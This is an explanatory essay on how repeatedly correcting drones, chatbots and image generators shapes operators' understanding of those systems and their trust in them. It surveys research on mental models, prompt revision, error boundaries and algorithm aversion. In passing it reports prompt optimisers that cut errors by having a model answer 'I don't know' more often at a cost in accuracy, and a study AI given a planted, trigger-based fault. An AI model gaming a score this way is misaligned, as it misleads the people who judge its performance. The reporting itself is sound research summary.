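# How repeated correction of a machine shapes what its operators understand and how far they trust it

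## What happens when an operator corrects a machine again and again?

People who work with automated or AI systems rarely give just one instruction. A pilot enters a route into a flight computer, or an office worker asks a chatbot for a summary, and each checks the result, changes something and tries again. The operator is the person who gives the inputs and judges the results, and a round is one cycle of input, output and judgement. Over many rounds, the operator forms beliefs about how the system treats its inputs and how far to rely on it. This understanding and trust come from the same experience, but they may not match, and either can be wrong.

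### Three rounds with a search drone

Suppose a mountain rescue team is using a drone to look for a missing walker. The drone takes typed instructions, and before take-off its software draws the planned search area on a map. The operator believes the walker is on the gravel flats east of a river, below a footbridge. She types "search near the river". The map shows a strip that extends 100 metres from the water on both banks, along the river's whole length, and leaves out most of the flats. After this first round, she knows the plan is wrong but little about how the software chose it. The software might always turn "near" into 100 metres, or the distance might depend on the width of the river or on the drone's battery.

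In the second round she types "search within 300 metres of the river, downstream of the footbridge". The strip widens and now begins at the bridge, but it still covers both banks. In the third round she adds "east bank only", and the map shows the flats.

After three rounds, she has a good plan for her search area. She has learned that the software follows a distance in metres, can use a bridge as a boundary, and includes both banks unless an instruction excludes one. She still doesn't know how it will interpret "near" at a lake tomorrow, a question the first round raised, because she stopped using the word.

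In the second and third rounds she used input revision, which means she changed her request and left the system as it was. A correction tells the system that its output was wrong or what the output should have been. She would have given one if she had pressed a "wrong area" button or typed "no, near means 300 metres". In a chat, one sentence often both revises the request and corrects the output. The difference matters because a revision needs only a better request, while a correction is wasted unless the system can use it. Giving a correction also makes the operator spell out a fault, and in some experiments it lowered people's trust in the system.

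### Static, context-keeping and learning systems

If the operator types her original instruction, "search near the river", again in a fourth round, what appears on the map depends on the kind of system she has.

A static system treats the same input the same way in every round, so the 100-metre strip comes back on both banks even after the operator corrects it. This is inconvenient, but it lets her change one word of the input at a time and attribute any difference in the map to that word. What she worked out last week also still holds. From correcting the output, she learns only that corrections have no effect on the system.

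In a context-keeping system, the internal parameters stay fixed, but the answers depend on earlier turns. A chatbot built on a language model typically works like this within a conversation. A drone of this kind might now show the 300-metre strip on the east bank, because her earlier instructions are still part of the input. She sees the combined effect of "near" and everything she typed before it. She can still test "near" without those instructions by opening a new session, where the 100-metre strip should return.

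A learning system changes its behaviour in response to the operator's corrections. After she tells it that "near means 300 metres", the wider strip may appear in a new session, at a lake, or on the screen of a colleague who never asked for it. The correction can therefore improve the system while making some of what she learned about it in the first round out of date.

Within a single session, a context-keeping drone and a learning drone can produce identical maps. An operator who doesn't know which one she has may rely on a correction that will be gone tomorrow, or overlook one that will still apply. An assistant whose software saves notes from one conversation and loads them into the next also behaves, from its operator's point of view, much like a learning system, although none of its parameters have changed.

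### Why the first instruction misses

In *Cognitive Engineering* (1986), the psychologist Donald Norman gave the standard account of why "near the river" fails. He wrote that people hold goals in their own terms, while a machine's controls and states are defined in physical terms. He described this mismatch as two gulfs. The gulf of execution lies between what the person intends and what the interface accepts, and the gulf of evaluation lies between what the interface displays and what the person wanted to know.

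Norman divided the crossing into seven stages. The person sets a goal, forms an intention, works out a sequence of actions and carries it out, then perceives the state of the system, interprets it and evaluates it against the goal. The drone operator's goal is to find the walker, and her intention is to cover the flats. She tries to put that intention into terms the software can use with "near the river". She then perceives a shaded strip, interprets it as 100 metres a side and judges that it misses the flats. Norman offered the stages as an approximation; in practice people skip some and repeat others.

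His own refrigerator shows why repetition may not be enough to close the gulfs. It had a freezer compartment and a fresh-food compartment, and two controls whose labels suggested one control for each temperature. In fact the controls interacted. In Norman's notation, with *M*₁ and *M*₂ for the settings and *V*₁ and *V*₂ for the two temperatures,

*V*₁ = *f*(*M*₁, *M*₂) and *V*₂ = *g*(*M*₁, *M*₂),

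so that each temperature depends on both settings. Someone who moved one control at a time and saw the result at once could work out *f* and *g* by trial. But the temperatures took 24 hours to settle, long enough for the owner to forget what the last adjustment had been, and the instruction plate gave no idea of the mechanism. Norman suspected that the refrigerator had one cooling unit and one thermostat, and he thought that a plain description of what each control did would probably have made it workable. A drone that shows its planned area before take-off lets the operator try again within seconds. If the only feedback were a report after the flight, she would be nearer to the position of the refrigerator's owner.

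People face a similar problem with each other, and they have routines for it. Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in Communication*, analysed a recorded conversation in which a man asks a woman whether she and her husband have a car. She replies "have a car?", he says "yeah", and she then answers no. On their account, he had not asked his question until she showed that she had understood it. Every contribution to a conversation therefore has a presentation phase, in which one person says something, and an acceptance phase, in which the other gives evidence of having understood. Clark and Brennan call this process grounding. It ends when both people believe that the listener has understood "to a criterion sufficient for current purposes".

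Clark and Brennan also distinguish several states a listener may be in: not noticing that anyone spoke, noticing without hearing properly, hearing the words correctly without grasping what the speaker meant, and understanding. These distinctions help in judging what a machine displays. A message such as "Instruction received: search near the river" shows only that the words arrived. The map is closer to what they call a relevant next turn, because a wrong plan reveals that the machine misunderstood the instruction, just as an irrelevant answer reveals that a listener misheard the question.

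Their account also explains why a sensible operator starts with a vague phrase. Speakers try to keep down the total work that both sides do before an utterance is accepted, and a rough phrase with a quick repair often takes less work than a perfect sentence. The comparison with conversation is limited, because grounding requires a *mutual* belief and mapping software with fixed rules has no beliefs about whether the operator has understood it. With the static drone, the operator has to do all the checking.

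### Two meanings of "bidirectional"

Researchers often call the loop between operator and machine bidirectional, and they mean two different things by it.

Some writers use "bidirectional" to mean that information passes both ways. Ahmed, Anni and Rony (2026), in *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration*, write that "bidirectional feedback" keeps trust in line with what a system can do, gradually, over repeated interactions. (Most of the feedback they discuss, such as signals of uncertainty and reports on performance, runs from the machine to the person.) Even the static drone is bidirectional in this sense, since words go in and a map comes back.

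Others mean that both parties change. Norman saw only two ways to bridge his gulfs: the designer could move the system closer to the user by building a better interface, or the user could move closer to the system through training and experience. A learning system changes during use, in response to the same corrections the operator is learning from. Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues (2019) have this mutual adjustment in mind when they describe explanation as a "co-adaptive" dialogue in *Explanation in Human-AI Systems*, a review for a US defence research programme on explainable AI.

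The two meanings are easy to confuse. An argument that two-way feedback helps operators understand a machine may be sound for a drone with a clear map and unchanging behavior, but that doesn't mean operators will understand a drone whose treatment of "near" changes from week to week.

### Understanding, trust and reliance

A mental model is a person's picture of how a system works, which they use to predict what it will do. Norman held that people develop these models by interacting with the system, and that what they already know influences the models they form. His earlier chapter in *Mental Models* (1983) adds that the models are usually technically inaccurate, incomplete and unstable, because people forget the details, but that they have to be functional. For example, the operator may believe that "near" means 100 metres when the software computes a distance from the slope of the ground,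 but her model still works well on flat land.

Predictability is how well the operator can say in advance what the system will do with a given input. One could test it by asking her to sketch the strip before the map appears. It depends on the person as much as on the machine, so a drone that she finds predictable may baffle a new volunteer.

Most of the field starts from the definition of trust in Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004). They define it as the attitude that an agent, either a person or a piece of automation, will help someone achieve their goals "in a situation characterized by uncertainty and vulnerability". Trust is therefore relevant only when the outcome is uncertain and the operator has something to lose. Some researchers instead define trust as a willingness to make oneself vulnerable to another party, but Lee and See prefer to distinguish the attitude from the intention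 and the act. In their scheme, beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to action if circumstances allow.

Reliance is the act, such as accepting the plan and letting the drone fly it. Trust makes people more likely to rely on a machine, but other factors also affect whether they do. A team with no helicopter and an hour of daylight left may fly a drone it distrusts, and an operator who trusts the drone may leave it in its case because setting it up takes too long. An experiment that counts how often people accept a machine's output measures reliance, and trust is only one of the factors that could have affected the count.

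Calibrated trust is trust that matches what the system can do. Lee and See give real cases of misuse, which comes from too much trust, and disuse, which comes from too little. When the navigation system of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers, which undermined the controllers' potential benefits.

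Trust should match a machine's overall capability, but it should also rise and fall by a fitting amount as that capability varies, which Lee and See call resolution. It should also attach to particular functions and moments, which they call specificity. Suppose the drone finds people easily on open ground and hardly ever under trees. An operator with one middling level of trust for the whole machine could be right on average, but would trust it too little on open ground and too much under trees.

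Under these definitions, a person can trust a machine without understanding it. A volunteer has watched the drone find walkers on twenty flights but has no idea what its software does with the word "near". In Lee and See's terms, the volunteer's trust rests on performance (what the automation does), not on process (how it works) or purpose (why its designers built it). This is reasonable, because on their account trust is useful when a complete understanding is impractical. The volunteer's trust is also well calibrated as long as the twenty-first search resembles the others, but it is more fragile than trust with several bases because it has only one.

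An operator can also understand a machine well and distrust it for that reason. Suppose a technician knows that the software takes the river's course from a ten-year-old map, and that a flood has since moved the channel. She can predict to the metre where the software will put the strip, and she expects it to be in the wrong place. She doesn't trust the plan because her mental model of the software is excellent. More rounds with a machine can likewise raise anyone's understanding of it while lowering their trust.

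### Tool or teammate?

Some researchers conclude that a machine in a loop like this should meet the standards people expect of a colleague. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2014) name three in *Coactive Design*. Observability means that each party shows the other the relevant parts of its status and of what it knows about the task. Predictability means that each acts regularly enough for the other to plan around it. Directability means that each can influence what the other does. Designers should aim for enough of each rather than the maximum, since too much information can be as harmful as too little. The drone operator needs all three to see the planned area, compare it with what she expects, and change it.

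The requirements can conflict. Klein, Woods and colleagues (2004), in *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a "Team Player"*, pointed out that making a machine more adaptable may make it less predictable, and that operators may be reluctant to adapt to a machine that keeps adapting to them. For example, a drone that learns is easier to direct because corrections have a lasting effect on its behavior, but this also makes it harder to predict.

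The language of teams replaced an older picture, supervisory control, in which a person assigns tasks to machines and monitors their performance. It is hard to say who first used the phrase "human-machine teaming", but researchers on automation were already writing about "team players" in the early 2000s. In 2011, *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues) described the aim as machines that work less like tools and more like teammates. American planning documents spread similar terms. A 2009 robotics roadmap refers to human-robot teams, and later military and civil aviation roadmaps refer to "manned-unmanned teaming", meaning crewed and uncrewed vehicles that operate together. *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming* (Chen, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) defines human-machine teaming as a partnership in which humans and machines pursue a shared objective through interaction and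 communication, and argues that machines must now be teammates "rather than mere tools".

People dispute whether a machine can be a teammate, and some of the doubters helped popularize the idea. Klein and colleagues argued that joint work rests on a "Basic Compact", an often unspoken agreement to pursue shared goals, repair misunderstandings and give notice before dropping out. They wrote that no existing or foreseeable automation could fully enter into such an agreement. At best, a machine might one day join a team as a young child or a novice does, taking language literally and missing nuance. That comparison is now dated, because current language models cope with loosely worded instructions, ask for clarification and lay out a plan before they act. The point about agreement has held up better, because a system can produce the sentence "I will tell you before I change the search area" without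 committing to do so.

Part of the disagreement over whether a machine is a tool or a teammate comes from treating separate questions as one. RC Trust's *Tool or Team-Mate?*, a German research centre's November 2026 summary of a conceptual paper by ten researchers, separates what a system does, how people experience it, and what role and responsibilities it ought to have. For example, a drone that proposes its own search areas does some of a colleague's work, and the rescue team may come to treat it as a teammate, but the team leader is still responsible if they search the wrong valley. *“Collaborating” with AI* (2022) proposes a third description, treating the technology as a "counterpart" within a larger system of work.

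The label matters to an operator who repeatedly corrects a machine mostly because of the expectations it creates. People who tell a colleague that "near" means 300 metres reasonably expect not to have to repeat it, but if the drone is a static system, its operator will have to repeat it every time.

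## How do operators learn the way a system reads their inputs?

The drone operator got a good search plan without learning what the software does with the word "near". To learn that, she would have to use some of her rounds as tests. Suppose she is considering a fixed rule, under which "near" always means 100 metres, and a width rule, under which the distance grows with the width of the river. Both rules fit the one strip she has seen, so she considers them equally likely.

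### What one round is worth

She types "search near the river" for another river in the district, and the map again shows a strip of about 100 metres. If the fixed rule is right, she would expect to see this nine times in ten, allowing for the odd mistake in reading the map. If the width rule is right, she would expect it three times in ten, because most of the district's rivers are wider or narrower than the first. The result is therefore three times likelier under the fixed rule. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, multiplies her old odds by this ratio:

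new odds = old odds × (chance of the output under the fixed rule ÷ chance of the output under the width rule).

Her odds go from 1:1 to 3:1, so she should now be 75% confident in the fixed rule. If a third river gives the same strip, the odds become 9:1 and her confidence 90%. A strip of a different width would have shifted the odds more, toward the width rule. Its probability is 10% under the fixed rule and 70% under the width rule, so it would have lowered her confidence in the fixed rule from 50% to 12.5%.

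She can also run a better test at a stream half as wide as the first river, where the width rule would produce 100 metres perhaps one time in twenty. That result is 18 times as likely under the fixed rule, so seeing it once would raise her confidence in the fixed rule from 50% to about 95%.

Learning a system's rule is harder when its outputs are noisy. *How to Ask the AI* (2026), a survey of research on prompting, notes that the same prompt (the text a person gives a language model) can produce different responses on different attempts, and that a slight rewording can also change the response. Such a system may still be static, in that the chance of each output stays the same from round to round, but each output is weaker evidence about the rule behind it. Suppose a certain result turns up 60% of the time if the operator's rule is right and 40% of the time if it is wrong. The ratio is now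 1.5, so five such results in a row raise her confidence in the rule from 50% to 88%, and she needs a sixth to pass 90%.

Six in a row would also be lucky, because even if her rule is right, four results in ten will point against it. Each of those cancels a result that supports the rule, so she would need 30 rounds on average to get six results ahead.

People who generate images as a hobby or for a living seem to have worked out for themselves how to test a prompt. For *Promptify*, Brade, Wang and colleagues (2023) interviewed six people who posted regularly in an online forum for the image generator Stable Diffusion. All six coped with its randomness by generating batches of 30 to 50 images, mainly to find one they liked. One of them also tested new keywords by comparing a set of images made with the keyword to a set made without it. This is a sound experiment because only the keyword changes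 and there are several images for each version.

Changing two things at once can make a round useless as a test. Suppose the operator wonders whether "close to" means a longer distance than "near", or whether the distance depends on the width of the river. She types "close to" at a wider river, and the strip comes out wider. Both rules predicted that, so the ratio is 1 and her odds don't change. Two changes are fine if their effects show up separately. In her second round with the drone, she changed the distance and added the footbridge together, but she could tell the effects apart because the distance changed the strip's width and the footbridge changed where it began.

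The arithmetic is also limited to comparing the rules she has thought of. If the distance depends on the drone's battery level, and the battery was full every time she tried, she could become 95% confident in a wrong rule.

### Ten attempts at one picture

The largest experiment on how people revise their inputs used text-to-image systems, which turn a written prompt into a picture. For *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2025) recruited 2,059 people online in December 2023 and analysed results from 1,893. Each participant saw one of 15 target images, such as a marketing picture or a photograph of a building, and had 25 minutes to make at least ten attempts to reproduce it. The researchers paid each participant $4, plus $8 if their best image ranked in the top fifth. They told participants that the system did not remember earlier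 attempts.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of three systems and did not tell them about the assignment. The first was OpenAI's DALL-E 2. The second was its successor, DALL-E 3, with a hidden instruction to use the participant's words unchanged. The third was DALL-E 3 as it normally ran, with the language model GPT-4 rewriting each prompt before the image system received it.

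To score a prompt, the researchers generated ten images from it, to reduce the effect of chance, and measured each image's cosine similarity to the target. This measure compares the lists of numbers that a neural network called CLIP assigns to two images. Participants whose prompts went to DALL-E 3 without being rewritten scored 0.0164 higher on average than those with DALL-E 2, or about 0.19 standard deviations. They also wrote prompts that were 24% longer, and the difference in length grew over the attempts. The extra words added detail, since nouns and adjectives made up almost the same share of the prompts in both groups. DALL-E 3 users were also more likely to keep and refine an earlier prompt than to start afresh.

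To separate the effect of the better system from the effect of the different prompts, the researchers ran the DALL-E 2 users' prompts again on DALL-E 3. If *Q*(system, prompts) is the average score, the total gain splits into two parts:

model effect = *Q*(new system, old prompts) − *Q*(old system, old prompts)

prompting effect = *Q*(new system, new prompts) − *Q*(new system, old prompts).

The model effect was 0.0084, or 51% of the gain. The prompting effect was 0.0079, or 49% of the gain according to the paper's summary and 48% according to its results section. The DALL-E 3 users' prompts did no better on DALL-E 2 than the prompts its own users had written, so the longer descriptions helped only on a system that could follow them.

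The two percentages make the split look more exact than it is. The gain was modest, and the evidence for the prompting effect (*p* = 0.024) is much weaker than that for the model effect (*p* < 10⁻⁸).

Jahani and colleagues also offer a small economic model of why people should put more effort into prompts for a better system. Output quality is 1 − *e*^(−*θsx*), where *θ* is the system's capacity, *s* the user's skill and *x* the user's effort, and each unit of effort costs *k*. The best amount of effort is then

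*x*\* = ln(*θs*/*k*) / (*θs*).

They infer that effort rises with capacity, but by their formula it rises only while *θs* is less than about 2.7 times *k*. If effort is little burden, the formula predicts that people do less work on a better system, because they are already close to a perfect result. The participants wrote more with the better system, so the experiment supports the claim better than the algebra does. The experiment also supported the model's prediction that a better system narrows the gap between skilled and unskilled users. Weaker performers gained more from the upgrade, but the part of the gain that came from prompts did not differ detectably with skill.

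The experiment showed that ordinary people can adjust to a system by trial and error in under half an hour, but not how much they learned about the way the system read their words. It measured how close their images came to the target, not whether they could predict an image before it appeared. Someone who found that long prompts scored well could keep writing them without knowing why they worked. The researchers also did not establish which kinds of change, such as added detail or different wording, produced the improvement.

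### When the system rewrites the request

Participants whose prompts GPT-4 rewrote still did better than those using DALL-E 2, by 0.0069, but the rewriting removed 58% of the advantage that DALL-E 3 gave without it (95% confidence interval 40% to 76%). The researchers read the rewritten prompts and found that GPT-4 had often added details nobody asked for or slightly changed the meaning. These participants were trying to copy a particular picture, whereas someone who just wants an attractive picture of a chair may welcome such changes.

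Hidden rewriting can give the image system a worse description of the target, and it can also make it harder for participants to learn how the system reads their prompts. The experiment does not separate these effects. Suppose someone adds "wooden" to "a chair by a window", and the next image shows a wooden chair in warm evening light. The light may have come from "wooden", from chance, or from a phrase that GPT-4 inserted only the second time. Because the rewriting can change more than the word the participant added, the round is a weaker test of what that word does. Displaying the rewritten prompt would at least have shown participants what the image system received.

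GPT-4 was writing for general image quality, while the participants wanted fidelity, so this result is not evidence against every kind of automatic rewriting. A rewriter designed for fidelity might have raised their scores, although it could still have made it harder for them to learn what their own words did.

### Do newer systems still need this?

OpenAI has since replaced both DALL-E systems, and the 49% figure may not hold for current ones. People might have less to adapt to if a system handles loose wording better, or they might get better results from a more capable system by adding detail that older ones ignored.

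One result from text systems suggests that adapting a prompt to a new model can matter little. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (2026) took a prompt that its developers had tuned for Claude 3 Haiku, a language model from 2024, and ran it on the newer Nova 2 Lite. Neither rewriting by hand nor automatic optimisation produced a prompt clearly better than the original. Some of the optimised prompts cut errors on the first test set by getting the model to answer "I don't know" more often, but they lowered accuracy on a second test set. The task was fixed question answering and specialists had written the prompts, so the result is weak evidence of how a newcomer learns to describe a picture.

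People using a more recent visual system struggled to learn from their revisions at all. In *From Prompts to Worlds*, Pyae (2026) watched 24 people who had used general AI tools before try Marble, a commercial system that builds a three-dimensional scene from a text prompt. They could get the theme and mood they wanted but had trouble controlling layout, scale and number. One participant asked for one table, some sofas and three people sitting down, and the scene did not reliably match.

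When small revisions had no predictable effect, many participants understandably gave up on fine-tuning and rewrote the whole prompt. This changed everything at once, so they couldn't tell from the next scene which words mattered. Marble also added spatial details that the prompt hadn't specified, which made it hard to connect a phrase to its result. Each scene took 8 to 16 minutes to generate, and sometimes more than 30, while the whole task was limited to 30 to 45 minutes. The delay was a milder version of the problem with Norman's refrigerator, which took a day to respond to its controls. Few participants would have had time for the six rounds that a noisy system requires even with luck.

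### Models that revise prompts

Developers increasingly use another language model to revise prompts, which gives a useful comparison with human operators. In *RLPE* (October 2026), Singhal, Maamari and Tambwekar trained one model, the advisor, to write prompts for a second, the task model. The advisor saw ten questions that the task model had attempted, with its responses and a mark for each, and wrote a single prompt for all further questions of that kind. It was rewarded according to how well the task model performed with that prompt. The advisor was a small model, Qwen 3.5 with 9 billion parameters, and the task model during training was always OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b.

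The researchers never trained the advisor to revise an existing prompt. To test whether it could, they gave it and two much larger models from July 2026 the same ten starting prompts, with fresh examples of how the task model had performed under each. The table shows how many percentage points the revisions added to the task model's accuracy on Enigmata, a set of puzzles, and BIG-Bench Extra Hard, a set of difficult reasoning problems.

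| Model revising the prompts | Gain on Enigmata | Gain on BIG-Bench Extra Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Advisor trained with RLPE | +9.6 | +4.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +2.8 | +4.4 |
| Claude Opus 5 | +2.0 | +4.2 |

General ability isn't enough to make a model good at prompting another model. On the puzzles, a small model that had practiced prompting this particular task model improved its results more than three times as much as either of the larger models did. On the reasoning problems, the three performed about the same.

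What the advisor learned carried over only partly to other task models. When it wrote new prompts for the puzzles, gpt-oss-120b, a larger model from the same family as the one used in training, scored 12.3 points higher on average. GPT-5 nano gained 1.2 points, while GPT-5.4 nano lost 2.7, Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 1.7 and Gemma 4 lost 3.4. Some of the advisor's skill seems to be knowledge of how one family of models responds to instructions, much as the drone operator's knowledge of "near" applies to one piece of software.

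When a model revised its own prompts, further rounds added little. Almost every gain was under 3 points, except that the untrained version of the small model gained about 9 on a block-stacking task, where its prompts had been poor. This may be because a model's first attempt already addresses most of the problems it can diagnose, leaving little for the second to correct.

Like the image experiment, this work measures results. In one prompt, the advisor forbids the task model to write "I guess" or "maybe" and tells it to trace every step of a calculation. Such an instruction can raise scores even if it isn't based on an accurate theory of how the task model fails. The advisor also had advantages few people have, including ten marked answers for each revision and 12,800 trial prompts in each training run.

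Automatic revisers can also look more methodical than they are. *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (2026) followed a program that revises prompts made up of five sections. It changed an average of 4.3 sections in the first round, but only 1.3 per round over the next two, when it received a report of which answers its last edit had fixed or broken. The report does not seem to explain the narrower edits, because in a small follow-up test the second-round edits were just as narrow without it, at 1.6 sections against 2.0 with it. The report did seem to make the edits less disruptive, since an average of 3.1 answers per round switched between right and wrong with it and 5.2 without it.

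### What makes a system's errors learnable

An operator who knows how a system reads her words may still not know when its answers will be wrong. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) call the division between the cases a system gets right and those it gets wrong its error boundary, and they describe what makes this boundary easy to learn. A boundary is parsimonious if a short description covers it. For example, a medical system that errs on young patients with low blood pressure has a simpler boundary than one that also errs on old patients with high blood pressure. A boundary is non-stochastic if the description separates every error from every correct answer. A boundary is also easier to learn when fewer features describe each case, because the operator has fewer patterns to consider.

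They tested these ideas with a game set on an assembly line. An AI system called Marvin judged whether each passing object was defective, and the player either accepted its judgement or pressed a button to get the right answer. Accepting a correct judgement earned 4 cents, accepting a wrong one cost 16 cents, and pressing the button earned nothing, so a player should accept only when Marvin was more than 80% likely to be right. Players could not judge the objects themselves, so they could do well only by learning when Marvin failed. Each version of the game had 25 players, and the researchers dropped the lowest-scoring quarter to screen out people who weren't trying.

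On average, players came closer to the best possible choices as the rounds went on, but one player's record shows how uneven the process can be. Marvin failed on every small circle and nothing else. After losing money on a small red circle, the player began to override Marvin on small red circles but kept accepting its answers on small blue ones. Several losses later she was overriding it on the blue ones too, but then she mistakenly accepted a red one. She treated all small circles alike only after about 45 rounds, and she made no mistakes from then on. Bansal and colleagues describe her early belief as over-fitted, because it was narrower than the actual pattern of failures. A player who distrusted Marvin on all small shapes would have over-generalised.

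Players scored lower when Marvin's errors followed two separate patterns instead of one, and when the objects had more visible features. In some versions, Marvin failed on only 85% or 70% of the objects that fitted the pattern and was always right about those that didn't. This slowed players down, but the share who chose correctly still rose over time. In another version, Marvin failed on 85% of the objects that fitted the pattern and 15% of those that didn't, and the share of players who chose correctly stayed near 50%.

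The payoffs may partly explain that last result. When Marvin was always right outside the pattern, accepting its judgement there earned 4 cents each time. When it was wrong on 15% of those objects, accepting earned an average of 1 cent, and a single loss cancelled four wins. A player who understood the pattern perfectly might still have pressed the button to be safe, and the game would have counted that as a wrong choice.

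Operators who know when a system fails can work around the fault as well as decide when to overrule the system. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021) describes a study in which people commanded units in a battle game with the help of an AI that had a planted fault. In one version, the AI stopped attacking whenever there was an enemy in the bottom left of the map and the player had an odd number of marines. Players who worked this out could use their own units to lure enemies away from that corner and then leave the AI to fight. The paper suggests that people may form a better team with a simpler, more consistent AI than with a more capable one whose behaviour they can't predict.

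That recommendation has a drawback, because the simpler system will also fail at things the other could do. Bansal and colleagues more carefully recommend that developers weigh the accuracy they give up against the human mistakes they prevent. They also advise against updates that introduce new errors where users have learned to rely on a system.

### Conclusions from a single round

Marvin's players saw the true answer after every round and played many rounds, but people outside a laboratory often stop after one or two. In *Why Johnny Can't Prompt*, Zamfirescu-Pereira, Wong and colleagues (2023) gave people without AI expertise a tool for designing a chatbot through prompts. The participants tried changes unsystematically and tended to over-generalise from a single success or failure. They also expected the model to take instruction as a person would, which led them away from prompts that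 might have worked.

A single success with a noisy system is weak evidence that a wording works. If success is 1.5 times as likely with a wording that works as with one that doesn't, one success should raise someone's confidence in the wording from 50% to 60%. Someone who treats the matter as settled is acting as if that ratio were ten or twenty times as large. A single failure is no better as evidence, and it may do more lasting harm, because someone who decides that a system can't do something has no reason to try again and discover that it can.

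*Why and When LLM-Based Assistants Can Go Wrong* (2024) observed 16 people using AI assistants to get help with software. Some did not seem to recognise that the wording of a prompt affected the quality of the answer, and one thought the assistant worked the "same as a search engine". Participants also called the written advice on prompting unnecessary, because they found it quicker to keep trying their own prompts.

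The difficulty of judging the outputs can't fully explain these failures. In *How Beginning Programmers and Code LLMs (Mis)read Each Other*, Babe, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) had 120 beginning programmers describe problems in words for a model that writes code, and checked automatically whether the code was correct. The students still struggled to write and edit prompts, even for problems at their own level.

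*Substance Beats Style*, a study of how students edit such prompts, looked at why. The amount of necessary information in a prompt predicted success, while weak technical vocabulary was only correlated with failure. Students got stuck making trivial edits. A student might change "list" to "array" three times without ever saying what the program should do with an empty one. If the missing information is what matters, the code will fail after each edit, and none of the failures will show what is missing.

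People also generalise from one kind of question to another. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, asked people how likely a language model was to answer a given question correctly, showed them how a model had answered a different question, and asked again. They collected 18,972 of these judgements across 79 kinds of task. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, the second estimate was the same as the first. The changes that did occur were consistent enough for a small language model to predict which pairs would cause them.

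These inferences matter because they determine what people use a system for. Let *t*(*x*) be 1 if the system answers question *x* correctly and 0 if it doesn't, and let *h*(*x*) be the share of their questions that people devote to *x* after seeing some of its work. Its accuracy in use is then

Σ *h*(*x*) *t*(*x*),

which can be lower for the better of two systems. To adapt an example from the paper, suppose one system can do arithmetic and nothing else, while another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but fails at single-variable calculus. People see the limits of the first and give it only arithmetic, so it is always right. They assume that the second can handle all mathematics and give it equal amounts of all three, so it is wrong a third of the time.

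Vafa and colleagues found signs of this with real models. On the questions people would choose to give them, larger models did better than smaller ones when mistakes did little harm, but worse when mistakes did serious harm, because people became overconfident about the most capable models. Those models, including GPT-4, are now old, and current ones fail on different questions. The respondents also saw only one answer before giving their second estimate, so the survey doesn't show how much of their overconfidence ten or twenty rounds would have removed.

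## Does giving corrections raise or lower trust?

The drone operator could correct a bad search plan by redrawing the strip on the map with her finger instead of rewriting her instruction. This might raise her trust in the drone because she now has some say over what it does, or it might lower her trust because she has just spent a minute attending to one of the drone's mistakes. Researchers have found evidence for both effects, mostly in different kinds of experiment.

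### Having a say

The case that giving corrections raises trust rests partly on studies of people working together. In 1995, Korsgaard, Schweiger and Sapienza reported an experiment with existing management teams. Members trusted the team leader more, and felt more committed to a decision, when the leader considered their input and it influenced the outcome. This was partly because members who had a say thought the procedure was fairer. A 1996 study by Van den Bos, Vermunt and Wilke found that people trusted a decision procedure more if they could contribute to it.

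In *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust*, Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2020) used two earlier studies to predict how people would react to a machine that takes corrections. They noted that trust fell when people gave input and the decision-maker ignored it, so they expected corrections to raise trust in a machine that improved afterwards and lower it in one that didn't.

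There was some reason to doubt that the comparison between a leader and a drone would hold. A leader who listens shows team members something about her intentions, which Lee and See would count as evidence of purpose. A drone that accepts a correction shows little about anyone's intentions, and the need for the correction gives the operator evidence of poor performance.

### Adjusting a forecast

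People also seem to hold mistakes against machines more than against each other. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) found that people lost confidence in a statistical forecasting method faster than in a human forecaster after seeing both make the same mistake. Many preferred the human even after watching the statistical method do better. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) looked for a remedy by testing whether people would accept an imperfect method if they could change its answers.

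Participants used nine facts about each of 20 real high-school students to predict the student's percentile rank on a standardised maths test, and could earn a bonus for accuracy. The researchers offered them a statistical model and told them its forecasts were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Most participants had to decide at the start whether to use the model or rely on their own forecasts. The groups differed in how much they could change the model's forecasts if they chose to use it.

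| Changes allowed to the model's forecasts | Share who chose the model |
|---|---|
| Experiment 1 (288 people): none | 32% |
| Experiment 1: any change to 10 of the 20 | 73% |
| Experiment 1: up to 10 percentiles each | 76% |
| Experiment 2 (816 people): none | 47% |
| Experiment 2: up to 10 percentiles each | 71% |
| Experiment 2: up to 5 percentiles each | 71% |
| Experiment 2: up to 2 percentiles each | 68% |

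The option to change forecasts by up to 2 percentiles attracted almost as many people as a limit of 10, even though a change of 2 can do little about an average error of 17.5. Participants also changed the forecasts less than they were allowed to, moving them by an average of 5.0 percentiles when the limit was 10 and 1.3 when it was 2. Dietvorst and colleagues concluded that people want some control over the outcome, but not necessarily a lot of it.

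These choices measure reliance, and participants made them before seeing any of the model's forecasts, so they don't show that making adjustments changed anyone's trust. The option to adjust may have made people more willing to choose the model because they no longer had to give up their own judgement entirely. The option doesn't address a distrust specific to machines, because it also made people more willing to use another person's forecasts. In a further experiment, it raised the share who chose the person's forecasts from 21% to 41%, and the share who chose the algorithm's from 46% to 69%.

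A third experiment, with 818 people, came closer to measuring trust. The researchers made half of the participants use the model's forecasts unchanged for ten students, and let the rest adjust them, either by up to 10 percentiles or without limit. Those who could adjust the forecasts were more satisfied with the process, though not significantly more confident that it had performed well. Everyone then learned their average error and chose a method for ten more forecasts. The people who had been able to adjust the forecasts had more confidence in the model relative to themselves, and 30% of them chose to use it unchanged, compared with 12% of the others.

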